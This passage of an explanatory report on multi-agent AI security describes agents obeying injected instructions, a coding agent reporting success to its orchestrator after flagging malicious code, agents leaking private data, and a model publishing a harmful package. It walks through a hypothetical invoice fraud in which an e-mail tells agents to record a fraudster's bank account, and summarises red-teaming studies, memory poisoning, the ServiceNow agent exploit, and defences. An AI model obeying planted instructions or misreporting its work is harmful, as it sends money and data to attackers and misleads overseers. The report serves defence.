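A filter on incoming mail can catch some indirect injections, but it doesn't inspect the messages between agents or the old entries that agents retrieve from memory.

### A false change of bank details

Suppose a fraudster has got into Calder Print's mailbox and altered a genuine invoice for £12,400. The e-mail now gives a new bank account. It also contains text telling any AI agent that reads it to save the new account as one the company has already confirmed.

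1. The intake agent writes the usual five details to the shared memory. It adds a sixth entry with the new account, marked as confirmed.
2. The records agent finds the matching order and delivery, and notes that the invoice is in order. For the bank account, it refers to the new entry, which is more recent than the supplier file.
3. The payments agent reads the entries and drafts a transfer to the fraudster's account.
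4. The payment software holds the draft because it exceeds £10,000. The clerk sees a familiar supplier, the expected amount and a reassuring note, and approves.

Every agent had a chance to stop the payment.

| Agent | When it could have refused | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | When the e-mail asked for more than the extraction of five details | The request arrived in the same text as the invoice, and nothing prevented a sixth entry |
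| Orchestrator | When the intake agent returned an entry that nobody had asked for | It checked that the task was finished, not what the result contained |
| Records | When the new account differed from the one in the supplier file | Its task was to match the order, and "confirmed" suggested that someone had already checked the account |
| Payments | When it drafted the first transfer to a new account | It never saw the e-mail, and it treated the shared memory as the company's own records |

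The clerk could have refused too, but the screen didn't show the account number or the date it had changed.

Security specialists would call the payments agent a confused deputy, because it used its power to move money on behalf of a fraudster who has no such power. All four agents stayed within their permissions. The false entry also remains after the payment, so when Calder Print sends a real invoice for £900 next month, the money will go to the fraudster without the clerk seeing the draft. The rule that blocks a transfer when the account differs from the supplier file would stop both payments, provided that no agent can change the file in response to an e-mail.

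### Experiments with groups of agents

Malicious text that copies itself can travel further along a chain of agents than text that doesn't. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested this in *Prompt Infection* with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. The first agent in each chain read a document containing the malicious text, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on its output. In the main attack, each agent had to repeat the whole malicious text to the next one. In the baseline, the first agent passed on only a single order.

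When all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying attack did 13.9% better than the baseline with GPT-4o and 209% better with GPT-3.5 for scams, malware and false content. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack's success rate fell by about 20%, but the baseline attack had trouble getting past the second agent. The exception was data theft, which required several agents to cooperate. With full histories and longer chains, the simpler baseline did better at it, probably because copying the text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the malicious text, but carried out the attack more accurately when it didn't ignore it.

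An attacker can also target the way agents coordinate. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, used web pages and files that imitated the status reports agents send when a task runs into trouble. The orchestrator responded by assigning further work to an agent that could run code, and that agent ran the attacker's code. The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each variant of the attack ten times.

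Attacks through a web page led the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the orchestrator. Three older kinds of injection succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. The success of the web page attack also varied widely by model. With MetaGPT, it worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reported averages seem slightly too low, since averaging the results for individual models in the same table gives 49% to 77%.

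One agent's refusal didn't always protect the others. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. So if the records agent objects to a new bank account, its objection has to block the payment, not just add a doubtful remark to the shared memory.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attack routes in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. Injection through tool results succeeded most often, in 43% of attempts, followed by injection between agents at 31%, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination at 28% and direct injection at 19%. For each kind of attack, these figures use the most vulnerable of three models from 2024, so they are closer to a worst case than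 an average.

### How newer models hold up

Scores against old attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In January 2025, CAISI reported tests of a single agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace from a benchmark called AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to design new attacks for this model, and tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments that had not been used to design them.

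A much larger test followed in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

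Those rates are hard to translate into the risk for a company. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, an advantage that few real attackers have. But the rates also include failed attempts by beginners, and a determined attacker needs only one success. Attacks succeeded against even Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. The attacks that worked on it were especially effective on the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants hijacked every model at least once. Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the competition's scenarios include unintended payments.

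Attackers can now automate the search for new attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Further training raised its success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra from 6.1% to 45.0%. Its ten-attempt success rate was only 7.3% against GPT-5.6-Sol, a more robust model that it had not trained against. An attacker with a large enough budget to train against Sol might raise that figure too, but the study did not test this.

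A model's resistance to prompt injection depends on the setting as well as the model, so a company can't assume that a score from one setting will apply to its own. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

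### How long a poisoned memory lasts

An injection that fails in one session can still succeed in a later one if the agent has stored it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. An agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session and injected nothing afterwards, so the text could affect later sessions only through the agent's memory.

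The table shows results for series whose tasks all came from one domain. For the last column, another model rewrote the text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Runs that stored some of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs with harm in a later task | Same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
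| Letta | Several levels of memory | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Storing the malicious text was not enough to cause harm. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often omitted the malicious part. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step sometimes removed the text before it reached memory. Even when an agent retrieved the original version of the text, it usually didn't act on it. In four of the systems, the attacker's goal was achieved in only about a quarter of the tasks where an agent retrieved the text.

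The poisoning also spread within the agent's memory. After acting on a false rule, the agent stored a record of the action, so later sessions could find both the rule and an apparent precedent for it. In the invoice system, a record of last month's payment to the fraudster's account could make the account look established. Deleting only the original entry would leave that record in place.

Other memories can stop the poison from taking effect, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues also tested mixed tasks after filling the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The poison then had no effect on later tasks with Letta, but with Memora it caused harm in 45% of runs. Ranking memories by importance doesn't solve the problem if a language model does the ranking. Lee and Tiwari added words to their malicious text that raised GPT-4o's importance score for it from 1.9 to 10 out of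 10.

Yang and colleagues tested one agent at a time. A memory shared between agents may be more dangerous, because the agent that retrieves an entry can have more powerful tools than the one that wrote it.

### Defences and what they cost

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on their six agents, separately and together. The first row shows the system protected only by warnings in the agents' prompts.

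| Defence | Direct injection | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Separate tool permissions for each role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
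| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The bottom row probably overstates how well the defences work. Paul and Nandy adapted their attacks to get round the warnings in the prompts, but not the four defences. They cite a review of 78 studies in which attacks adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Their overall figure of 4.2% for the combined defences also doesn't match the table, whose results average about 3.2%.

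Paul and Nandy measured the delay and false alarms that the filter caused, but didn't report whether the agents completed fewer tasks. The delay was small, at 225 milliseconds for a job of about five seconds, and the false alarm rate was 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of jobs with 15 messages would set off at least one false alarm. The company would have to have a person review those jobs, or lose them. The filter also made no difference to injection between agents, even though it inspected every message. They don't explain why, but an agent may rephrase an instruction so that it looks like an ordinary finding.

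The result for signed messages is also puzzling, because a signature proves which agent sent a message but not that the contents are true. In the invoice attack, the intake agent wrote the false bank account itself, so its signature would be valid. Paul and Nandy also attached a record of where each message's contents came from, which is probably more useful than the signature. The payment software could refuse any bank account whose record leads back to an e-mail.

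Marking untrusted text takes little effort but is weak on its own. Lee and Tiwari found that marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack, until they designed a counterattack that succeeded 76% of the time. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Together, the two methods stopped every attack in the tests, but the attacks were written by hand, and they warn that automated ones could do better. They don't report how either method affected ordinary work.

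Training a model to resist injection requires no work from the company that uses the model, and it seems to help to some extent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Across the competition's models, scores on a science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant, so how developers train a model probably matters more than its general ability. A model trained to distrust e-mails may also ignore harmless requests in them, such as the one about Calder Print's reference number.

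A stricter approach is to separate the component that plans from the one that reads untrusted text. In the invoice system, it could work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the company's own request. It writes a fixed list of steps, such as to extract the details, match the order and draft a payment.
2. A reading model sees the e-mail but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the order number.
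3. Ordinary software puts those values into the plan, keeps track of where each came from, and applies the company's rules before anything happens.

The e-mail can still supply a false amount, but it can't add a step or a sixth entry. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because some attacks worked on many models and scenarios with minimal changes. One family of attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

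This design is most limiting when the right next step depends on what the e-mail contains. If Calder Print writes that half the order will arrive in May and asks to be paid in two parts, the fixed plan doesn't fit, and a person has to take over. Triedman and colleagues point out that defences could block the flexibility that makes groups of agents useful for complex tasks. The company loses little flexibility, since most invoices follow the same few steps. The loss could be much greater for an agent that researches suppliers on the web, because each page it reads affects where it looks next.

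Checks before an agent writes to memory can stop an obviously malicious entry, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks "degrade sharply beyond direct corruption". As Yang and colleagues explain, some entries become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together, or when a later event triggers them. For example, one entry might state that Calder Print has moved to a new bank, and another that suppliers' most recent details take priority, and each could pass a check on its own.

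Stricter checks also make memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving a lot of information helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The results from Yang and colleagues fit this. When tested on questions about harmless conversations, A-MEM and Memora answered 77% and 75% correctly, while the other three systems answered 64% to 70% correctly. A-MEM and Memora also retrieved the poison most often. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but the company should expect to lose some convenience if it restricts what its agents can remember.

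### Whether injection can be eliminated

The case that injection can eventually be eliminated rests on models' rapid progress in resisting it. The Decoder reports that attacks failed in all 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model the company's most robust yet on an outside test of indirect injection. If each generation is harder to attack than the last, successful injection might become too rare or too expensive for most criminals to bother trying.

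OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Models still receive instructions and data together, and training only changes how likely they are to confuse the two. Attackers can also keep adapting after a developer has finished testing. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests came from changing the attacks while the model stayed the same.

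For now, the evidence favours planning to contain injection. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers look for scenarios that nobody tested rather than choosing at random. The trend is still encouraging, and a company that reads outside mail has good reason to prefer a more resistant model.

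Even a perfect defence against injection would stop only part of the invoice attack. The fraudster's e-mail contains both an instruction to record the account as confirmed and a false claim that Calder Print has changed banks. An intake agent that never obeyed an e-mail could still record that claim, because its job is to report what suppliers write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, despite its resistance to injection, accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The company can check the claim by phoning Calder Print on a number already in the supplier file before anyone changes the account.

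## Identity, permissions and third-party components

Phoning Calder Print resolves one doubtful request from outside the company, but agents inside the company send each other requests all day. The payment software has to verify which agent sent each request and whether that agent has the authority to make it.

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation means deciding what that person or program may do. Delegation means giving part of one's authority to another person or program, as when a clerk asks an agent to pay a bill.

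### Whose request the payment software sees

Suppose the clerk signs in and asks the orchestrator to pay an overdue Calder Print invoice for £900. The orchestrator passes the job to the payments agent, which requests the transfer through the payment software.

The payments agent receives a message from the orchestrator. Unless the message includes proof of the clerk's request, it is the agent's only evidence that anyone made one. The identity presented to the payment software depends on which credentials the payments agent uses.

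| Credentials on the request | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's password | The clerk's | The clerk paid | Nobody can tell the clerk's actions from an agent's |
| The orchestrator's key | The orchestrator's | The orchestrator paid | Neither the clerk nor the payments agent appears |
| The payments agent's own key | The payments agent's | The payments agent paid | The software can't tell who asked for the payment |
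| The agent's own key and a signed record of the clerk's request | Only those that everyone involved shares | The payments agent paid for the clerk | Every tool must be able to read the record |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, favours something close to the last arrangement. It recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, with a link to the user or system that operates it. The permissions for the clerk's request would then be

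$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{clerk}} \cap P_{\text{orchestrator}} \cap P_{\text{payments}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Each of the first three sets on the right contains the payments that a person or agent may make or request. $P_{\text{task}}$ contains only the £900 payment to Calder Print. The sets have to include requests because many clerks are allowed to request payments but not send them. If the formula counted only payments the clerk could send, the result would be empty and the company would never pay anyone.

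Most of the company's invoices arrive by e-mail, and no clerk starts the process. The authority for those payments has to come from a standing rule, such as one that allows the system to process invoices from approved suppliers, because the sender of the e-mail has no authority over the company's money.

### Borrowed and stolen authority

The payments agent in the invoice fraud was a confused deputy because it used its own authority on behalf of a fraudster who never had its credentials. An attacker who impersonates an agent instead steals its key and makes requests in its name.

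The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews that access only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do.

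The right defence depends on what the attacker does with the tool. If the tool leaks the agent's key, a key that expires within minutes limits the damage. If the tool feeds the agent carefully worded requests, the agent uses its own valid key, so early expiry offers little protection. Narrower permissions help in both cases. The agencies invented the scenario, so it does not show how often such attacks happen.

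Shared credentials make impersonation easier and harder to trace. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. Some also run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts. If all four invoice agents shared one key, cancelling it after a theft would stop all four.

Many agents use API keys, fixed codes that a program presents to a service. An API key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who copies it can use it. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Full logs kept for investigations can therefore expose keys to thieves, unless software removes the keys first.

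Permissions that a system checks only at start-up cause a different problem. In another hypothetical scenario from the agencies, a customer-support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which receives broad access at the start. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its stored authorisations, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A failure could be harder to notice in the invoice system, where an agent that started on Monday might go on acting with the clerk's authority after the clerk leaves the company on Tuesday.

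### How harmless permissions combine

Suppose the company adds an enquiries agent to answer suppliers' questions by e-mail. Security staff review each agent separately.

| Agent | What it can do | Why it passes review |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read e-mails from anyone | It can't open supplier files or send e-mails |
| Records | Read suppliers' bank details | It has no contact with outsiders |
| Enquiries | Send e-mails to anyone | It can't open supplier files |

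An outsider writes to ask for a list of suppliers and their bank accounts, supposedly for an audit. An intake agent puts the request in the shared memory, a records agent adds the answer, and an enquiries agent sends it. The outsider has stolen no credentials, and every agent has stayed within its permissions.

Reviewers can look for such routes by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent that can read its output, then searching for a path that leads from an outsider to private data and back out. If five agents all read and write the same memory, there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ arrows, so information can pass from any agent to any other. Letting each agent read only the entries its task requires leaves far fewer arrows.

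The company has to block only one step in the path. For example, ordinary software could restrict the enquiries agent to e-mail addresses on file and, when it deals with a supplier, to that supplier's own records. A fraudster with access to Calder Print's mailbox would then learn only Calder Print's details. Reviewers would have to repeat the search whenever an agent gained a permission or a connection.

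Restricting access to each file separately may not be enough, even for employees. A clerk might have good reason to open any one supplier's file, but no reason to have a list of every supplier's bank account. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

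### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, also promotes "least agency", which means giving an agent no more freedom to act on its own than its task needs. The two ideas roughly match IMDA's distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy.

Under least privilege, the records agent could read supplier files but not change them. Under least agency, it would follow a fixed procedure to compare an invoice with an order and could not search elsewhere or ask other agents for help.

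Least agency can make least privilege easier to achieve. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can set minimum permissions when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. An agent with less freedom has more predictable needs, so the organisation can give it tighter permissions. However, the agent will also refer more cases to a person, such as unusual invoices.

The company needs to limit both an agent's freedom to plan and its permissions. A payments agent with no freedom to plan could still do great damage if its one permitted action were to send any amount to any account. NIST warns that an agent with narrow permissions may gain wider ones by finding forgotten credentials or exploiting a weakness in other software.

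### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells companies software for tasks such as running IT help desks, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures business software, found that a user with few permissions could exploit these agents to read confidential records.

Costello's test used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One sorted help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also set up an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read other people's.

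1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket with a malicious instruction in its description.
2. The administrator set the sorting agent to work on that ticket.
3. The sorting agent followed the instruction and recruited the agent that could change records.
4. The second agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it.

In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the system. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was enabled throughout.

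Three default settings let the agents find each other. The language model supported agent discovery, agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and every newly published agent was discoverable. The attack also depended on the agents' tools running without a person's approval. AppOmni does not say how many customers had this combination of settings, and it describes its own tests rather than attacks by criminals.

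The agents acted with the privileges of whoever had started the task, in this test the administrator. Tying an agent to a user, as NIST recommends, was therefore not enough. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket but had asked the agent only to deal with a different one. Credentials limited to that request would have blocked the copying.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This leaves customers to find and change the settings themselves, although AppOmni says that most administrators don't know about the components that connect the agents. A safer default would leave agents disconnected until an administrator connects them, but customers who want agents to cooperate would have more work to do.

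AppOmni recommends requiring approval before agents change records or send e-mails, and putting agents in small teams that each have one task. It accepts that separate teams would limit the damage but not prevent every attack. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, having announced a product in November 2025 that protects Now Assist agents against prompt injection (AppOmni, 2025).

### A credential for one payment

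A credential for the clerk's request might say:

> The payments agent, acting for the clerk through the orchestrator, may send a payment of £900 to the account on file for Calder Print. This permission can be used once and expires at 10:15.

The company's identity software signs this text cryptographically, so the payment software can detect any alteration. The credential combines several controls that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

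The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys. Agents should also authenticate each other before they exchange messages. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that also makes the agent prove it holds a secret key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it.

The credential also expires after ten minutes. If a thief steals it at a random moment, it has five minutes left on average, compared with six months for a key that the company replaces once a year. But a program can easily send a payment in five minutes, so the single-use limit matters more here than the expiry time.

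At every call, the payment software checks the credential and confirms with a central service that the clerk still has authority, Calder Print is still an approved supplier, and the agent is still on the register. If the central service breaks down, payments stop, because for a company paying invoices, a delay is usually better than sending money without a check.

Finally, the credential records the chain of delegation from the clerk to the orchestrator to the payments agent. An investigator could use this record to see who asked for the payment, although the company's governance rules still determine who is accountable for it. Each handover should pass on the same authority or less. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging standard that aims to do this along chains of people and agents. The agencies also want each delegation to have an expiry time.

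A valid credential can still contain a false account number, so ordinary software should take the number from the supplier file, not from the shared memory.

### What NIST has finished

NIST considers existing standards good enough to start building on now. They include OAuth 2.0, which lets one program give another limited access to a service, and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, is more cautious, and told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed results than the identity infrastructure organisations have put in place can provide.

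A company that controls all its own agents can plausibly use the existing standards, but it will have more trouble when its agents deal with those of other companies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One session was about tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan also asks what an agent's identity reveals about the person it acts for.

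NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues appeared in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In it, NIST planned a practical guide with examples built in its laboratories. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers a summary of the responses, but no such guide. For now, the project also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. In September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

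A separate NIST project is adapting SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. It will produce "overlays", each of which selects and adjusts controls for a particular use. The proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In October 2026, more than a year after NIST published the proposal, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for either kind of agent system. (The project took its new name from a US executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.)

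For now, the invoice company has to choose its own controls from the existing catalogue. A sensible order would be to replace shared keys first, since this requires no new standard, and then limit each credential to one task.

### Tools and agents from outside

Suppose the company adds an outside developer's tool that converts foreign invoices into pounds. A model chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An agent could therefore choose a tool described as "the official converter, always use this first" over a better tool with a plain description. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a very similar name.

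The agencies recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, and keeping a list of approved tools and versions. The company could write the descriptions itself, but it would have to update them whenever a tool changed.

A company's approval of a third-party tool covers only the version it reviewed. The developer can change the tool later, and some tools load new software while they run. If the tool runs on the company's own computers, the company can keep a cryptographic hash of its code and description and block the tool if either changes. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on the developer's server, where the code can change without the company noticing.

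For such a tool, the company can limit what it sends and check what comes back. The converter needs an amount, a currency and a date, but not the supplier's name. Ordinary software can reject any reply that isn't a number, or that implies an exchange rate far from yesterday's, so a malicious instruction in the reply would never reach an agent.

A harmful component can spread quickly. During one of Anthropic's 2026 tests, a Claude model published a harmful package that 15 systems ran. Waiting a day before installing any new package would have protected all of them. The same wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so a person should be able to waive it. Agents' tools often depend on public packages too, although this incident wasn't an attack on those tools in particular.

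After an incident like this, a company has to find out quickly whether it uses the component. A software bill of materials is an inventory of a software product's components, and the agencies advise organisations to consult guidance on these inventories when they buy agents. For an agent's tools, the inventory should also list the exact version, where the tool runs, and which agents can use it and with what permissions. The inventory won't show whether a component is safe, and it goes out of date if a tool loads new packages on its own.

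Outside agents call for similar caution. Calder Print might use an agent to chase late payments. Authentication could prove that a message came from that agent, but not that anyone at Calder Print had approved the message. If a fraudster had taken over the agent, its messages would still pass the check. The invoice company should let the agent ask about Calder Print's invoices, but not change a bank account or assign work to the invoice company's agents.

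## Privacy when agents share data and memory

Agents with genuine identities and sensible permissions can still pass information to the wrong place. Suppose Ines Moreau, a freelance photographer, takes the pictures for the company's catalogue and emails an invoice. The invoice includes her personal bank account number, which the company needs to pay her but not to answer another supplier's question about delivery dates.

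In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, give the example of medical data, which may properly reach a doctor but not a bank's loan officer.

Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. Moreau's account number can be private even though she prints it on every invoice. Privacy also differs from security, which keeps out unauthorized people. Poor security can compromise privacy, as when injected instructions make an agent hand over data, but privacy can also fail without an attack.

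### How an account number leaks without an intruder

Moreau's account number could leave its proper context in several ways:

- Message: the intake agent forwards her whole e-mail instead of five details, and the orchestrator copies it into its instructions to the enquiries agent.
- Tool call: an agent sends the complete invoice to the outside currency converter.
- Log: an engineer who is investigating a different fault reads the full prompt.
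- Summary: the records agent lists the year's freelancers for the marketing department, and includes their account numbers beside their fees.
- Later task: another photographer asks how the company pays freelancers, and the enquiries agent retrieves Moreau's entry and quotes it as an example.

Small risks add up over a task. If each of six messages has an independent 3% chance of including the number unnecessarily, the chance of at least one disclosure is $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17%. If the same feature of an invoice triggers every leak, the chance could be as low as 3%.

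### Leakage that the final answer doesn't show

A company that checks only what its system tells outsiders will miss most of these routes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much such a check would miss, using 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Pairs of agents carried out the tasks, with one coordinating and the other doing the work. A typical task came with 29 sensitive details, of which the agents needed three. A run counted as leaking if any unneeded detail appeared in the place being checked.

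| Model | Runs that leaked in the final answer | Runs that leaked in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All 4,979 runs | 27.2% | 68.8% |

Shared memory leaked in 46.7% of runs. In a smaller sample, agents put unneeded details into tool calls in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. Single agents given the same tasks leaked at a rate of 43.2% in their final answers, which was higher than the rate for multi-agent systems. Splitting the work therefore reduced leaks in the final answers, while sensitive details spread inside the system.

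Checking only the final answer would miss about six in ten of the paper's leaking runs. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of all runs, and in 41.7% of all runs it leaked internally while the final answer was clean. The paper states that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem because 41.7% is a share of all runs, not just those that leaked.

Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, so attacks don't explain these results, though El Yagoubi and colleagues partly attribute the high rate in messages to the attacks included in half the tasks. Their separate tests of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of only 28% to 35%. The amount of leakage therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup of the agents and tasks.

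The standard is also strict, since a message between two agents in the same company can break it even if no outsider sees the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured violations of a rule against unnecessary sharing, which they distinguish from a higher risk of a later breach and from an actual breach. For the invoice company, unnecessary sharing becomes more serious if the message ends up in a log that dozens of employees can read.

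### When sharing helps with the task

Leakage is harder to prevent when the private information is relevant to the task. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three to seven agents on 200 negotiations, such as dividing a budget, with each agent acting for a different person. No agent was an attacker, yet even with explicit instructions about what to keep private, agents running on GPT-5 revealed 25.0% of the private information and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed 50.7%. Without the instructions, the figures were 35.1% and 56.0%. Most disclosures were hints, and with the instructions GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of the items.

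Models that leaked more also tended to meet more of the negotiation's requirements. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), the success rate was 6.3% on tasks with leakage of 10% or less, compared with 29.7% overall. Leaking may not have caused the success, since an agent that says very little will neither leak nor negotiate well.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,410 pairings of agents and tasks, using smaller open-weight models. In six-turn conversations, the model that shared the most task-required information (46%) also revealed 4.7% of the information it should have withheld. The model that revealed the least (0.8%) shared only 25% of the required information. Even 4.7% can matter, because each simulated person had an average of 147 personal details. If 100 of those were inappropriate for a task, the agent would reveal about five. Leakage was up to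 three times as high after six turns as after one.

Newer models still leak sensitive information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested single agents on 936 office tasks. In one, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager, and the agent included a sensitive background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although both completed at least 97% of the tasks. These leak rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

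The agents were more careful with details that look sensitive, leaking 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. Moreau's account number may therefore be safer than a remark in her e-mail that she is short of money.

Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak from 32.5% to 46.0% for Opus 5. If the runs had been independent, the share would have reached about 86%. Leaks seem to be concentrated in certain tasks, so the company should look for the kinds of invoice that lead its agents to share too much.

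### How the connections between agents matter

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with private details and had another try to obtain them by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. They arranged four to six agents in different networks and let them talk for up to ten rounds.

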